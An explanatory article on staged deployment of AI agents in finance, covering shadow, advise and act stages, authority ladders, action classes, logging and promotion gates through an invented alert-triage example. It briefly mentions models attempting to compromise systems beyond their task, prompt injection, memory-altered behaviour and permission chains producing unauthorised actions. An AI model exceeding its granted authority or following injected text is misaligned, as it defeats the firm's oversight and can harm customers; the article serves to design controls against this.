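# Shadow, advise and act: staged deployment of AI agents in financial operations

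## What shadow, advise and act mean

Shadow, advise and act are three stages in which a bank or trading firm can hand work to an AI agent. In the shadow stage, the agent works on live cases while staff handle the same cases as usual. The firm records the agent's output but does not act on it. In the advise stage, the agent makes a recommendation to a person, who decides what to do and does it. In the act stage, the agent carries out permitted actions without prior approval, within limits the firm sets. To move up a stage, the agent must pass a gate, which is a set of written criteria.

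No standards body or regulator appears to have defined "shadow, advise and act". The phrase describes a common practice that firms and researchers have documented under several names, which do not always mean the same thing.

### Agents and authority

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A chatbot only returns text, while an agent can also query a database, write to a case file, send a message or place an order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft that proposes a common way to describe what a financial firm's agent may do. It treats the ability to change things as the important difference between agents and chatbots. It reports that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and that agents at the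 Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 staff.

Little of this work has been done without human involvement. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which only 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. That figure is two years old and covers all types of AI, so it is a poor guide to how autonomous agents are today.

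Authority in a financial firm is specific and usually written down. An analyst may close a routine money-laundering alert but have to pass certain customers to a senior colleague. A credit officer may raise a borrower's limit up to a set ceiling. One clerk enters a large payment and another releases it. A trader may send orders only in certain instruments and up to a certain size. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) defines authority as the permissions to read, write, execute, communicate or transact, including any power to bind the organisation. It distinguishes authority from autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, without a person directing it. For example, a research agent that plans its own search through a thousand company filings but can write only to a scratch folder has a great deal of autonomy and almost no authority.

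The same playbook compares bringing in an agent with hiring an employee, because in both cases the firm assesses what the newcomer can do, grants access, arranges supervision and widens the job as trust grows. The comparison applies only to these steps. An agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose, so the firm has to use limits and records to get the protection that an employee's own caution would partly provide.

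### One alert in three stages

In an invented example, a bank's monitoring software flags a bakery's account because the bakery has deposited cash eleven times in four weeks, each time a little less than $10,000, the level above which US banks must report a cash transaction. Someone has to close the alert as harmless or escalate it to an investigator. The agent reads the account history and customer file and returns "close", with the explanation that the amounts are consistent with a busy shop's takings. The analyst on duty notices that on three of the days the bakery deposited cash at two branches forty miles apart, so she escalates the alert.

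In the shadow stage, only her decision counts. The agent's "close" goes into a log beside her "escalate", and the bank loses nothing if the agent was wrong. The log helps the bank answer a question that nlathia (2020), in *Shadow mode deployments*, posed for software in general: what if this system had been on? *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, calls shadow running the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent. It says shadow running tends to reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations, weaknesses to prompt injection (text planted in a document that the model follows as an instruction) and correction work that employees had been doing unnoticed.

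In shadow mode, however, everything after the agent and analyst first diverge is conjecture, because the agent's steps are not carried out. If the agent had chosen to write to the bakery for its till records, the letter would not have been sent, so there would have been no reply. The analyst's decision may also be wrong, so a careful programme adds adjudication, a second, independent review that settles what the answer should have been.

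In the advise stage, the agent's "close" recommendation and its reasons appear on the analyst's screen before she decides. She may still spot the two branches, or she may read a fluent paragraph about seasonal bread sales and close the alert. The bank is now measuring how the analyst and agent perform together, which can be better or worse than either alone. It relies mainly on overrides, cases where a person rejects or materially changes the agent's recommendation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft open standard for recording shared work, separates overrides that keep the agent's intent from those that replace it. Many overrides of the first kind suggest that the agent reaches the right decision but delivers it badly, while many of the second kind suggest that its judgement is wrong.

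A low override rate is harder to interpret. Weber and Taneja (2026) point out in *The Digital Apprentice* that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. Hsu and colleagues account for this in their definitions by classifying an agent at a more autonomous tier when the approval log shows consistently reflexive acceptance, whatever the software settings. On that view, a bank that wants an agent in the advise stage needs both the right configuration and analysts who take time over recommendations and sometimes reject them.

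In the act stage, the agent closes the bakery's alert itself. No one looks at it that day, and unless the bank samples closed cases, no one may look at it again. The firm can observe the consequences of the agent's actions only at this stage. It can see whether laundering continued, whether a customer complained, whether someone had to recall a payment, and whether the cap held. The firm wanted to know these things from the start, but finding them out can now involve real losses. It may also take a long time, since the bank may learn of a wrongly closed alert months later from the police or another bank.

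One agent can be at different stages for different actions. It might write its own case notes, recommend which alerts to close, and draft suspicious-activity reports that go only into the log. Weber and Taneja assign autonomy skill by skill for this reason. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair computer networks, similarly assigns autonomy by type of incident. After a run of failures in one category, the agent loses its authority only in that category.

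### Where shadow running comes from

Banks ran systems in parallel long before they had AI agents. When a bank replaces its ledger or payments software, it commonly keeps using the old system for a time, feeds the same transactions to the new one and reconciles the results. Finshape (2025), a vendor of banking software, applies this idea to AI, calls it "dual-run" and lists the lack of it as one reason pilots stall. The company argues that without parallel running, a bank cannot compare the new process with the old. This argument is sound, though Finshape has a commercial interest in making it.

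In software releases, shadow mode means that new code fully processes live requests and logs its decisions, but returns a default value as if it were switched off. nlathia describes it as a state between off and on, and values it because it tests performance on real, recent events without having to reconstruct past events from old data. Carmakers similarly run driver-assistance software while a human drives, and engineers compare what it would have done with what the driver did. Tesla described a "shadow mode" for its cars in 2016.

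Differences became harder to interpret when the practice moved from ledgers to judgement. Two ledgers given the same transactions should agree to the cent, so any difference is a fault in one of them. An agent and an analyst who read the same alert may differ because the agent is wrong, the analyst is wrong, or the case is close, so comparing their answers is no longer enough to score the agent.

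The word "shadow" is also now used more loosely. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* describes a customer-service agent that sends nothing to customers but adds private notes that staff can read and use. By the definitions above, that is advising, since the notes can change what staff do. In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, shadow evaluation comes late, after a report-only mode and a preview mode, and tests the real path by which a workflow writes changes. When someone says an agent "ran in shadow for six months", it is therefore worth asking who could see its output.

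### Published ladders

Several published schemes divide authority similarly. CHAP has three modes, and the Digital Apprentice has four tiers. The Agent Reliability Profile, the format that Hsu and colleagues propose, has five, adapted partly from the levels of automated driving. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) sets out four levels for wealth management, compliance, credit, trading and settlement. The table arranges them by what the agent and the person each do.

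| Scheme | Agent's work has no effect | Agent recommends, person acts | Person approves, agent acts | Agent acts without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, advise, act | Shadow | Advise | No stage | Act |
| CHAP (Shahid and colleagues) | Shadow: output recorded, never delivered | Trial: people review every result | Also trial | Production: policy sets how much people review |
| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | Pre-L0: observes, produces nothing | L0: isolated drafts, all under review | L1: approval before any external effect | L2: continuous monitoring, people handle exceptions |
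| Agent Reliability Profile (Hsu and colleagues) | No separate tier | T0: reads or suggests; T1: helps with single actions at a person's request | T2: approval of every material action | T3: hands over to a person when uncertain; T4: falls back to a safe state |
| Four levels (Han) | No level | Assist; recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |

CHAP is the closest match, and the others fit only roughly. In the first tier of the Digital Apprentice, the agent watches people work and produces no output, so there is nothing to score. The Agent Reliability Profile would place an agent in shadow mode in T0, along with an agent whose suggestions a banker reads every morning, although the two produce different evidence.

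The fourth column shows that the three stages leave out an arrangement many products use, in which a person clicks "approve" and the agent then carries out the action. The person still decides, as in the advise stage, but the agent already holds the credentials to close the case or move the money and needs only the click to do so. Hsu and colleagues observe that, judged by the type of action alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a smaller risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A firm that uses this arrangement does best to record it as a separate step between advise and act.

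A system higher on the ladder is not always more dangerous, either. T3 and T4 both belong to the act stage, but a T3 agent hands the case to a person when it cannot continue. One example is an agent that closes low-scoring trade-surveillance alerts and escalates unknown patterns. A T4 system, such as one that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, must fall back to a safe state by itself. People who watch a competent machine for long periods grow slow and inattentive. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

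All of these schemes are proposals. They provide terms and reasons for staged deployment, but there is little evidence so far that firms that deploy agents in stages suffer fewer losses than firms that don't. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a second language model as judge, but it measured the quality of the agent's output and did not test any decision to promote an agent to the next stage.

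### What an agent can do and what it may do

A stage defines what an agent is permitted to do. This is easy to confuse with what the agent is able to do, because firms tend to give more authority to agents that perform better. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, uses "capability" for how well an agent performs on evaluations and "autonomy" for how far it acts without a user's involvement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose the level of autonomy for any given set of capabilities, and need not treat it as an automatic result of better models.

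The most detailed treatment comes from outside finance. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates each system on two five-point scales, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. Reviewers first rate capability from C1 to C5, which sets a ceiling on autonomy, so a C4 system may receive at most A4. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it and who answers for it, and choose an autonomy level at or below the ceiling. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person invokes every task, the system goes back for redesign.

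Two of the company's systems sit one step below their ceilings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and run the whole repair (C4), but a person approves the consequential steps (A3) because a badly supervised repair can corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The second helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company confines it to advice (A2) because there is no independent source to check its conclusions against, and no one can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well. The company could move the first system between A2 and A3 as its safeguards change without rating its capability again. These cases illustrate the method but do not measure harm avoided.

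Han compares a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file with the same agent given the power to refuse the loan. The model may be identical, but in the second case the bank must be able to explain and reconstruct the refusal later. In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) describes a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction until the payment has the required approval. Software can enforce this distinction at two points. In Microsoft's *Run modes*, one setting determines whether an agent asks before it acts and another determines which resources it can reach. The agent can proceed only if both settings allow it.

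A system can also be allowed to act alone without having broad abilities. The card-payment system at T4 does one narrow task, and it acts alone because no person could approve a purchase in milliseconds and because preset rules limit every decision.

A good record in the shadow stage is therefore evidence about only one of the two questions, how well the agent performs. It is better evidence than a benchmark score because it comes from the firm's own cases, but it doesn't show how much harm an error would do or who could stop it. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, asks banks to settle those matters alongside capability. For some actions, the agent may never advance. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to remain at A1 to A3. For an agent to advance, Weber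 and Taneja require a recorded human authorisation as well as the evidence, but the system can withdraw autonomy automatically when quality falls.

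## Defining the agent's job, limits and record

Before the first shadow case, a firm needs to write down which system it is testing, what work the system will do, what it may access or change, and what the log will record. The firm can revise most of this later, but it cannot recover information missing from the log, such as what the agent read on a particular morning. Without that information, it can never calculate some of the scores it needs to decide whether to promote the agent.

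### The alert-triage agent

The bakery's fictional bank receives 2,000 money-laundering alerts a week. The agent reads each alert and chooses "close" or "escalate". An alert deserves escalation if a careful analyst, using the information available that day, would send it to an investigator. By this standard, 40 of the weekly alerts (2%) deserve escalation. The standard is lower than proof of laundering, and a second reviewer can apply it to a file.

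Under US rules, this judgement takes more than counting deposits. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious-activity reports, told banks that transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a report. A bank must report them only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the threshold. The bakery's use of two distant branches on the same day is therefore stronger evidence than its eleven deposits, which show little by themselves.

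The 2% is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks, counted about 16 million alerts and 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017, or one report for every 25 alerts. That ratio is a rough guide to escalations, because investigators drop some escalated alerts and can combine others into one report. At the other extreme, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal funds through their own accounts. Over 89% of the system's 302 alerts in a month were genuine, compared with 61% of 211 alerts under the older rules.

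The agent's two kinds of error have very different consequences. A wrong escalation wastes an investigator's time. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a bank survey in which suspicious-activity reports took an average of 21.41 hours to complete, ten times FinCEN's estimate, though an investigator would usually drop a false alarm long before completing a report. A wrong close may let laundering continue, and it can make the bank miss its filing deadline, which FinCEN generally sets at 30 days after the bank first detects the relevant facts. If the bank decides that one missed case is as bad as 100 wrong escalations, three possible agents compare as follows over a week.

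| Agent | Missed cases (of 40) | Wrong escalations (of 1,960) | Accuracy | Cost, in wrong escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 40 | 0 | 98.0% | 4,000 |
| Lenient | 8 | 50 | 97.1% | 850 |
| Cautious | 2 | 200 | 89.9% | 400 |

Ranking the three agents by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order. The ratio of 100 is a policy judgement, but of the last two agents, the cautious one is cheaper at any ratio above 25. The bank should set the ratio before it sees any results, so that it can't pick one that favours the agent it already wants.

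Real triage often has a third option between closing and escalating. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) includes "continue monitoring". The invented bank counts that as a close to keep the arithmetic simple.

### One configuration, one record

The log must be tied to something more specific than "the agent". Hsu and colleagues tie it to a deployment, which they identify by at least the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time when this combination was in effect. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and controls when to retry or stop. If several agents work together, the deployment's identity also includes how they connect and what each may delegate.

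Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The harness can also affect safety results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI tests of how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in the research set-up. That figure comes from one evaluation, but it shows that a score may mean little when the same model runs in different software.

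A vendor's results at another bank therefore describe a different deployment. They can help a bank decide what to test and reduce the work of testing, but they cannot replace the bank's own log. The same is true of results from the bank's own sandbox if the agent had read-only test credentials there and will have production credentials later.

A firm that requests the same model name from a provider may not always get the same underlying model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing agents, records both the name requested and the name the provider reports. An agent can also change without a new release through its memory. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, treat stored memory and learned skills as part of what a user authorises, since an agent can turn text it once read into a lasting rule about how to act.

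Taken literally, this would start a new record whenever someone corrected a typing error in the instructions, and no agent would collect enough cases. Zhang and Zhang propose listing in advance the kinds of change that leave a grant of authority in force, and suspending it after any other change. For the alert agent, the bank might continue the record after a change to the layout of the analyst's screen but not after a change to the instructions, the model or the data sources.

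### Four axes

Once the deployment has a name, Hsu and colleagues describe its limits on four axes:

- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does without a person, and who or what takes over when it cannot continue. These are the tiers T0 to T4.
- **Operating domain:** the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure for which the firm has assessed the agent.
- **Action classes:** two lists, one of what the agent may do and one of what it may not.
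- **Controls:** the limits around the agent, such as narrow credentials, spending caps, approval steps, logging and the ability to reverse a change.

Together, the axes define a testable claim that the agent works reliably at this tier, in this domain, for these actions and under these controls. Each part can fail separately. The tier is wrong if approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps working after a sanctions case enters its queue by mistake. The action claim is false if the agent's credentials would let it close a case that its written policy forbids it to close, even if it has never tried. A control counts as absent if it exists in a policy document but not in the running system.

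Hsu and colleagues include a worked profile for an alert-triage agent, and the invented bank borrows most of it. The agent's domain covers retail customers and two patterns: structuring (splitting cash to stay under the reporting threshold) and the rapid movement of funds through an account. It excludes trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies. Structuring made up 18% of alerts at the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that recorded alerts by type, so a good record on these two patterns could leave most of a real bank's workload untested. The invented bank's 2,000 weekly alerts include only those within the domain.

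The profile also sets floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that a good average cannot offset. The alert agent must never invent a fact in a case narrative or attempt a prohibited closure, filing or customer contact. An agent with a miss rate of 1% would still fail if it made up a single transaction.

### Twelve action classes

The action axis most directly affects when an agent can advance. Hsu and colleagues grade actions into twelve classes, A1 to A12, mainly by how hard they are to undo. These labels are unrelated to the A1 to A5 autonomy levels that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil. The last column gives the decisions the invented bank makes before shadow running starts.

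| Class | Example | Can the firm undo it? | Alert agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions or policy | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A2 Analyse | Score or reconcile data | Nothing to undo | Permitted |
| A3 Draft | Write a narrative for a person to use | Fully | Permitted |
| A4 Recommend or route | Propose a decision, escalate an alert | Fully | Permitted, but only logged in shadow |
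| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes | Prohibited for now |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partly | Prohibited for now |
| A7 Communicate externally | Write to a customer | With difficulty | Prohibited |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partly | Prohibited |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire | No | Prohibited |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a suspicious-activity report | No, and it has legal effect | Prohibited |
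| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it can increase other risks | Prohibited |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Can multiply the agent's reach | Prohibited |

The agent can either escalate an alert, which is routing (A4), or close it, which is a commitment (A6). An investigator can send an escalated alert back, so the bank could let the agent escalate alone long before it lets the agent close alone. That would save little work, because 98% of the alerts should be closed. Letting the agent close alerts alone would save the most time, but its errors would also be hardest to see, because anyone with access can reopen a closed alert but needs a reason to look at it first.

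The classes also explain why Hsu and colleagues rank an autonomous read-only agent as less risky than a one-click wire assistant. In an invented example, each handles 1,000 tasks a month. The read-only agent gets 50 lookups wrong, and the bank corrects or reruns them. The wire assistant drafts five payments with the wrong beneficiary, and the clerk catches four. The fifth goes out, and the bank may never recover the money. The wire assistant made a tenth as many errors but did more harm. A clerk approved every payment, but this protected the bank only when the clerk was paying attention.

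Hsu and colleagues say, however, that the table leaves out data leaks and theft. They record the sensitivity of the data separately because it can greatly raise the risk of a read-only agent. An agent that can read every customer's file is dangerous if it has any way to send text out of the bank. "Read-only" must also describe the agent's actual credentials, because an agent that has permission to write but is told not to is read-only only as long as it follows that instruction.

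### Authority by agent or by action

A firm can promote an agent as a whole or one action class at a time. The best reason to promote by action class is that success at one kind of action is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running software agents, points out that hundreds of successful service restarts do not show that the same system can safely replace credentials. Pooled scores can also hide a decline. If the alert agent's narratives get better while its recommendations get worse, its overall approval rate may not change.

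Narrow grants of authority suit financial work because firms already divide their employees' authority this way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that may trade a few liquid instruments in small amounts but may not use leverage, trade derivatives or transfer funds. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can qualify a customer on its own authority while its contract negotiation stays in shadow mode on the same call. The authority level for each skill is kept in a version-controlled file, so every change is recorded with its date.

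*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a proposal from Santander's AI laboratory, describes how permissions that are valid one by one can form a chain of actions nobody authorised. For example, if the alert agent can read customer files and later gains permission to email branches, it can send a customer's file to the wrong branch, even though neither permission looked alarming by itself. The same thing happens across agents when one retrieves data, another builds a payment and a third submits it.

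Splitting the record also leaves less evidence for each part. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that some rare, high-consequence actions will never produce enough local cases to justify autonomy, even if every case so far went well. Bad results in one class should often count against the agent in others, even though good results do not carry over. For example, if the same model drafts narratives and recommends closures, a strictly separate record would leave its closure score unchanged after it invented a transaction in a narrative.

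The better arrangement is to grant authority by action class, under a ceiling for the whole agent. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user fixes the ceiling at the start, and at any moment the agent has only the part of the proposed authority that falls within that ceiling. Good performance can activate more authority under the ceiling but can never raise the ceiling. They argue that past success may show competence but does not show that an agent will resist prompt injection. The agent's own session may also have produced some of the evidence in its favour.

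The alert agent's ceiling includes case notes and closures but excludes regulatory filings, customer contact and account freezes, however good its record becomes. To deal with combinations, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend a matrix of permitted actions by agent, workflow, tool, data domain and jurisdiction, and a map of which agents share data, tools or delegated tasks. The bank can check each new permission against both. It can also require a review of every class whenever an agent falls below any floor.

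### What to log for each case

The logging built into agent frameworks is unlikely to be enough. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) draws on a production deployment in consumer finance and finds that most frameworks kept logs suitable for debugging. Without extra engineering, however, none of them recorded each decision in a way that could support the reasons a lender must give for an adverse credit decision. A track record needs one entry per case, with the fields below.

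| Field | What to store | What the firm cannot work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Everything the agent could read at that moment, with sources | Whether the answer was right on the facts then available; how a new version would have done on the same case |
| Versions | Model requested and reported, instructions, harness, tools, policy | Any score for a particular deployment |
| Timestamps | When the alert arrived, and when the agent, analyst and adjudicator each answered | Speed, trends, missed deadlines; whether the agent answered before the analyst |
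| Output | Close, escalate or abstain, plus the reasons and any draft | Every score of the agent's decisions; the rate of invented facts |
| Stated confidence | The number the agent gave, before anyone adjusted it | Whether cases marked 90% are right 90% of the time; where to set a cut-off for human review |
| Tool calls | Each call proposed, allowed, blocked and carried out | How often the agent attempted something prohibited |
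| Human decision | Who decided, what, why, and whether they had seen the agent's answer | Agreement and override rates; differences between analysts |
| Later outcome | Any complaint, police request or new alert, with its date | Errors that the agent, analyst and adjudicator all made |
| Adjudicated answer | The second reviewer's decision and reasons | The miss rate and the rate of wrong escalations |
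| Cost | Model and data charges, and minutes of staff time | Cost per alert; whether the agent saves anything |

For the bakery, the entry would show that the alert arrived at 09:02 on a Tuesday and that the agent answered "close" at 09:04 with 91% confidence after six lookups. It would also show that the analyst, who had not seen that answer, escalated the alert at 10:40 because of the two branches, and that the adjudicator agreed with her nine days later. The bank can count this as both a miss and a confident error. It can also check the snapshot to see whether the agent overlooked the branch codes or the data feed failed to supply them.

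The snapshot and the version fields depend on each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that an auditor who reruns an old decision may get a different answer and be unable to tell whether chance, a changed model or a changed input caused it. It proposes a standard record that would let an auditor either reproduce the decision or explain the difference without relying on the agent's own account.

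Sources disagree about how much of that account to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, records the proposed action, the verdict of the software rules, any human approval and what actually ran. It leaves out raw reasoning because it differs between models, raises privacy concerns and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to store it. No score should depend on reasoning traces, though a bank can keep them for diagnosis where its contract allows. The reasons shown to the analyst should still be recorded in the output field, because they can influence her decision.

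A confidence figure needs similar caution. Shahid and colleagues treat it as a number the model outputs, and they do not claim that 90% from one model means the same as 90% from another. The bank can learn what its own agent's figures mean only by comparing them with adjudicated answers.

The log may contain less about the analysts' decisions than about the agent's. FinCEN says banks have no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious-activity report, and that if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. Most alerts end without a report, so an ordinary case system may hold few reasons for the decisions the agent will make most often. During the trial, the bank has to ask analysts to write a sentence explaining why they closed each alert, and give them time to do it.

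Later outcomes will be mostly blank, even when the bank does everything right. The American Bankers Association (ABA) says a bank typically hears nothing more after it files a report. Among banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey that tracked this, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Hearing nothing therefore does not confirm that a close was correct, and the bank should record the outcome as "unknown" instead of "correct". The bank will have to rely on adjudication to judge most decisions.

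Every alert the agent receives needs an entry, including those where it crashed, ran out of time or declined to answer. Suppose it times out on 100 of the week's 2,000 alerts, and 10 of those deserved escalation. If it misses 2 of the other 30 that deserved escalation, its miss rate is 6.7% when the timeouts are left out, but it failed to escalate 12 of 40, or 30%. Shahid and colleagues also keep deliberate abstentions separate from timeouts. An abstention may be good judgement about a hard case, while a timeout is a fault in the system.

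Shahid and colleagues make their log append-only, so a late police request is added as a new entry linked to the old one, and the original answer stays unchanged. They advise keeping sensitive material outside the permanent log, with a content hash (a short code computed from the file) to reveal any later alteration. The hash cannot restore a deleted file. If the bank deletes the snapshot after a year under its retention rules, it can no longer adjudicate or rerun that case, so it needs to set the retention period before the trial begins.

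## Setting the promotion criteria and the number of cases

The bank should write down the criteria for each gate before anyone reads the results. The people who judge an agent's record have often built the agent or promised savings from it, and almost any record can look acceptable to someone who chooses the standard afterwards. If the alert agent misses 4% of the cases that needed escalation, a bank with no written limit can then set the limit at 5%. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting thresholds after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias, and it proposes settling the measures, sampling and labelling rules in advance.

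Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports a real promotion that followed this practice. Wu had built a monitor that reads the daily output of a language-model system and flags errors disguised as plausible text, and had to decide when its verdicts should start to affect quality scores and page a person. Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions: no unfixed pattern of false alarms, either one confirmed detection or a clean run, and almost no running cost on clean days. The monitor raised no flags in 26 days and met all three conditions, so Wu switched it on. It also raised no flags in the next 12 recorded days, so under the rules Wu had frozen in advance, its live precision was "undefined" rather than the more favourable "no false alarms".

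Before the promotion, Wu also checked the switch and found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting, so a monitor marked "on" would have stayed in shadow mode. The clean-run condition was too weak, because the monitor met it without catching any live errors. A bank's promotion criteria should require a minimum number of cases in which the agent could have failed.

The gate should specify the deployment, the cases that count, the adjudicators, the limits, the dates when the bank will review the results, and what happens if the results are inconclusive. If someone finds a mistake in the gate, the bank should add a dated amendment and leave the original text in place.

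### Floors, trade-offs and the two gates

Most published promotion gates list criteria but leave the numbers blank. The sample promotion rule from Shahid and colleagues requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, limits on overrides and rejections, an abstention rate within an expected band, and human sign-off. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, likewise requires one rate to be zero and lets the operator choose targets for the others. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, gives numbers, including a 30-day measurement window, but labels them design targets and reports no measurements.

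Some criteria have to be floors, like those in the alert agent's profile. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives four examples of failures it would treat this way: unrestricted access to customer funds, unbounded use of tools, no immutable audit trail and an untested emergency stop. If scores were averaged instead, an agent with 98 for accuracy, 96 for stability, 97 for speed, 99 for cost and 0 for its emergency stop would average 78 and could pass a mark of 75.

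The table gives possible gates for the alert agent. Its numbers are illustrative except where the last column says otherwise.

| Criterion | Shadow to advise | Advise to act | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors, such as an invented transaction | None | None | Floor | Zero published by Shahid and colleagues |
| Policy violations, including blocked attempts | None | None | Floor | Zero published by Shahid and colleagues; counting blocked attempts is illustrative |
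| Serious errors: missed escalations | 95% upper bound of 10% | 95% upper bound of 1% | Floor | Illustrative |
| Minor errors: wrong escalations | 15% of harmless alerts | 10% of harmless alerts | Can be traded | Illustrative |
| Rare cases | Every listed pattern tested | 29 cases of each listed pattern, none missed | Floor | Illustrative |
| Abstention | 1–10% of alerts | 1–5% of alerts | Can be traded | Use of a band published by Shahid and colleagues; numbers illustrative |
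| Stability | 8 weeks, no clear decline | 13 weeks, including a quarter-end | Floor | Illustrative; Goujon uses 30 days |
| Reviewer quality | Two adjudicators agree on 90% of a shared sample | Analysts catch 90% of seeded errors (deliberately wrong recommendations) | Floor | Illustrative |
| Tested rollback | Staff have rehearsed removing the agent's advice from screens | Staff have rehearsed stopping the agent and reopening a day's closures | Floor | Tested stop published by Certavixx Technologies; details illustrative |
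| Named approver | Head of the alert team | Senior compliance officer who did not build the agent | Floor | Human sign-off published by Shahid and colleagues; roles illustrative |

The limit on missed escalations is looser for the first promotion because an analyst will still make every decision. The bank can accept more wrong escalations in return for fewer misses, at the ratio it set at the start, but a low rate of wrong escalations does not excuse a miss rate above the limit.

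The abstention rate needs both an upper and a lower limit, because an agent that abstains on half the alerts saves little work and one that never abstains may be guessing on the hard ones. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also recommends recording how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject a recommendation and how often they open the evidence.

Even a criterion of zero prohibited actions covers only what the agent did during the trial. Goujon points out that a zero count means little if the log covers few actions. The bank should therefore remove the agent's permission to take prohibited actions, whatever the count is.

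### How much a clean record proves

If the agent's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a clean record, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 clean cases and about 0.1% after 3,000.

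Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the exact form of this bound to criticise the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, though this figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the chance that the next action will fail. They calculate that an operator needs 29 clean runs to rule out a 10% failure rate, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. For 13 of their 33 classes of action, including deployments and changes to access rights, no number of clean runs is enough, because the actions are irreversible however good the agent's record is.

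The count *n* must include only cases in which the agent could have made the error in question. The alert agent can miss an escalation only when an alert deserves one, and about 2% of alerts do. A sample of 300 alerts therefore contains about six such cases, and even if the agent escalates all six, its miss rate could be as high as 39%. To reach the 1% bound, the bank needs about 300 alerts that deserved escalation, or roughly 15,000 alerts in total.

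A low rate can still produce many errors. With 40 deserving alerts a week, a 1% miss rate means about 21 missed cases a year. Taneja and Weber make the same point with 1,000 unattended actions at a 0.5% failure rate, where five failures are expected and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. They recommend that an operator first decide how many failures it can tolerate over a period, then use that number to work out the rate and the sample size.

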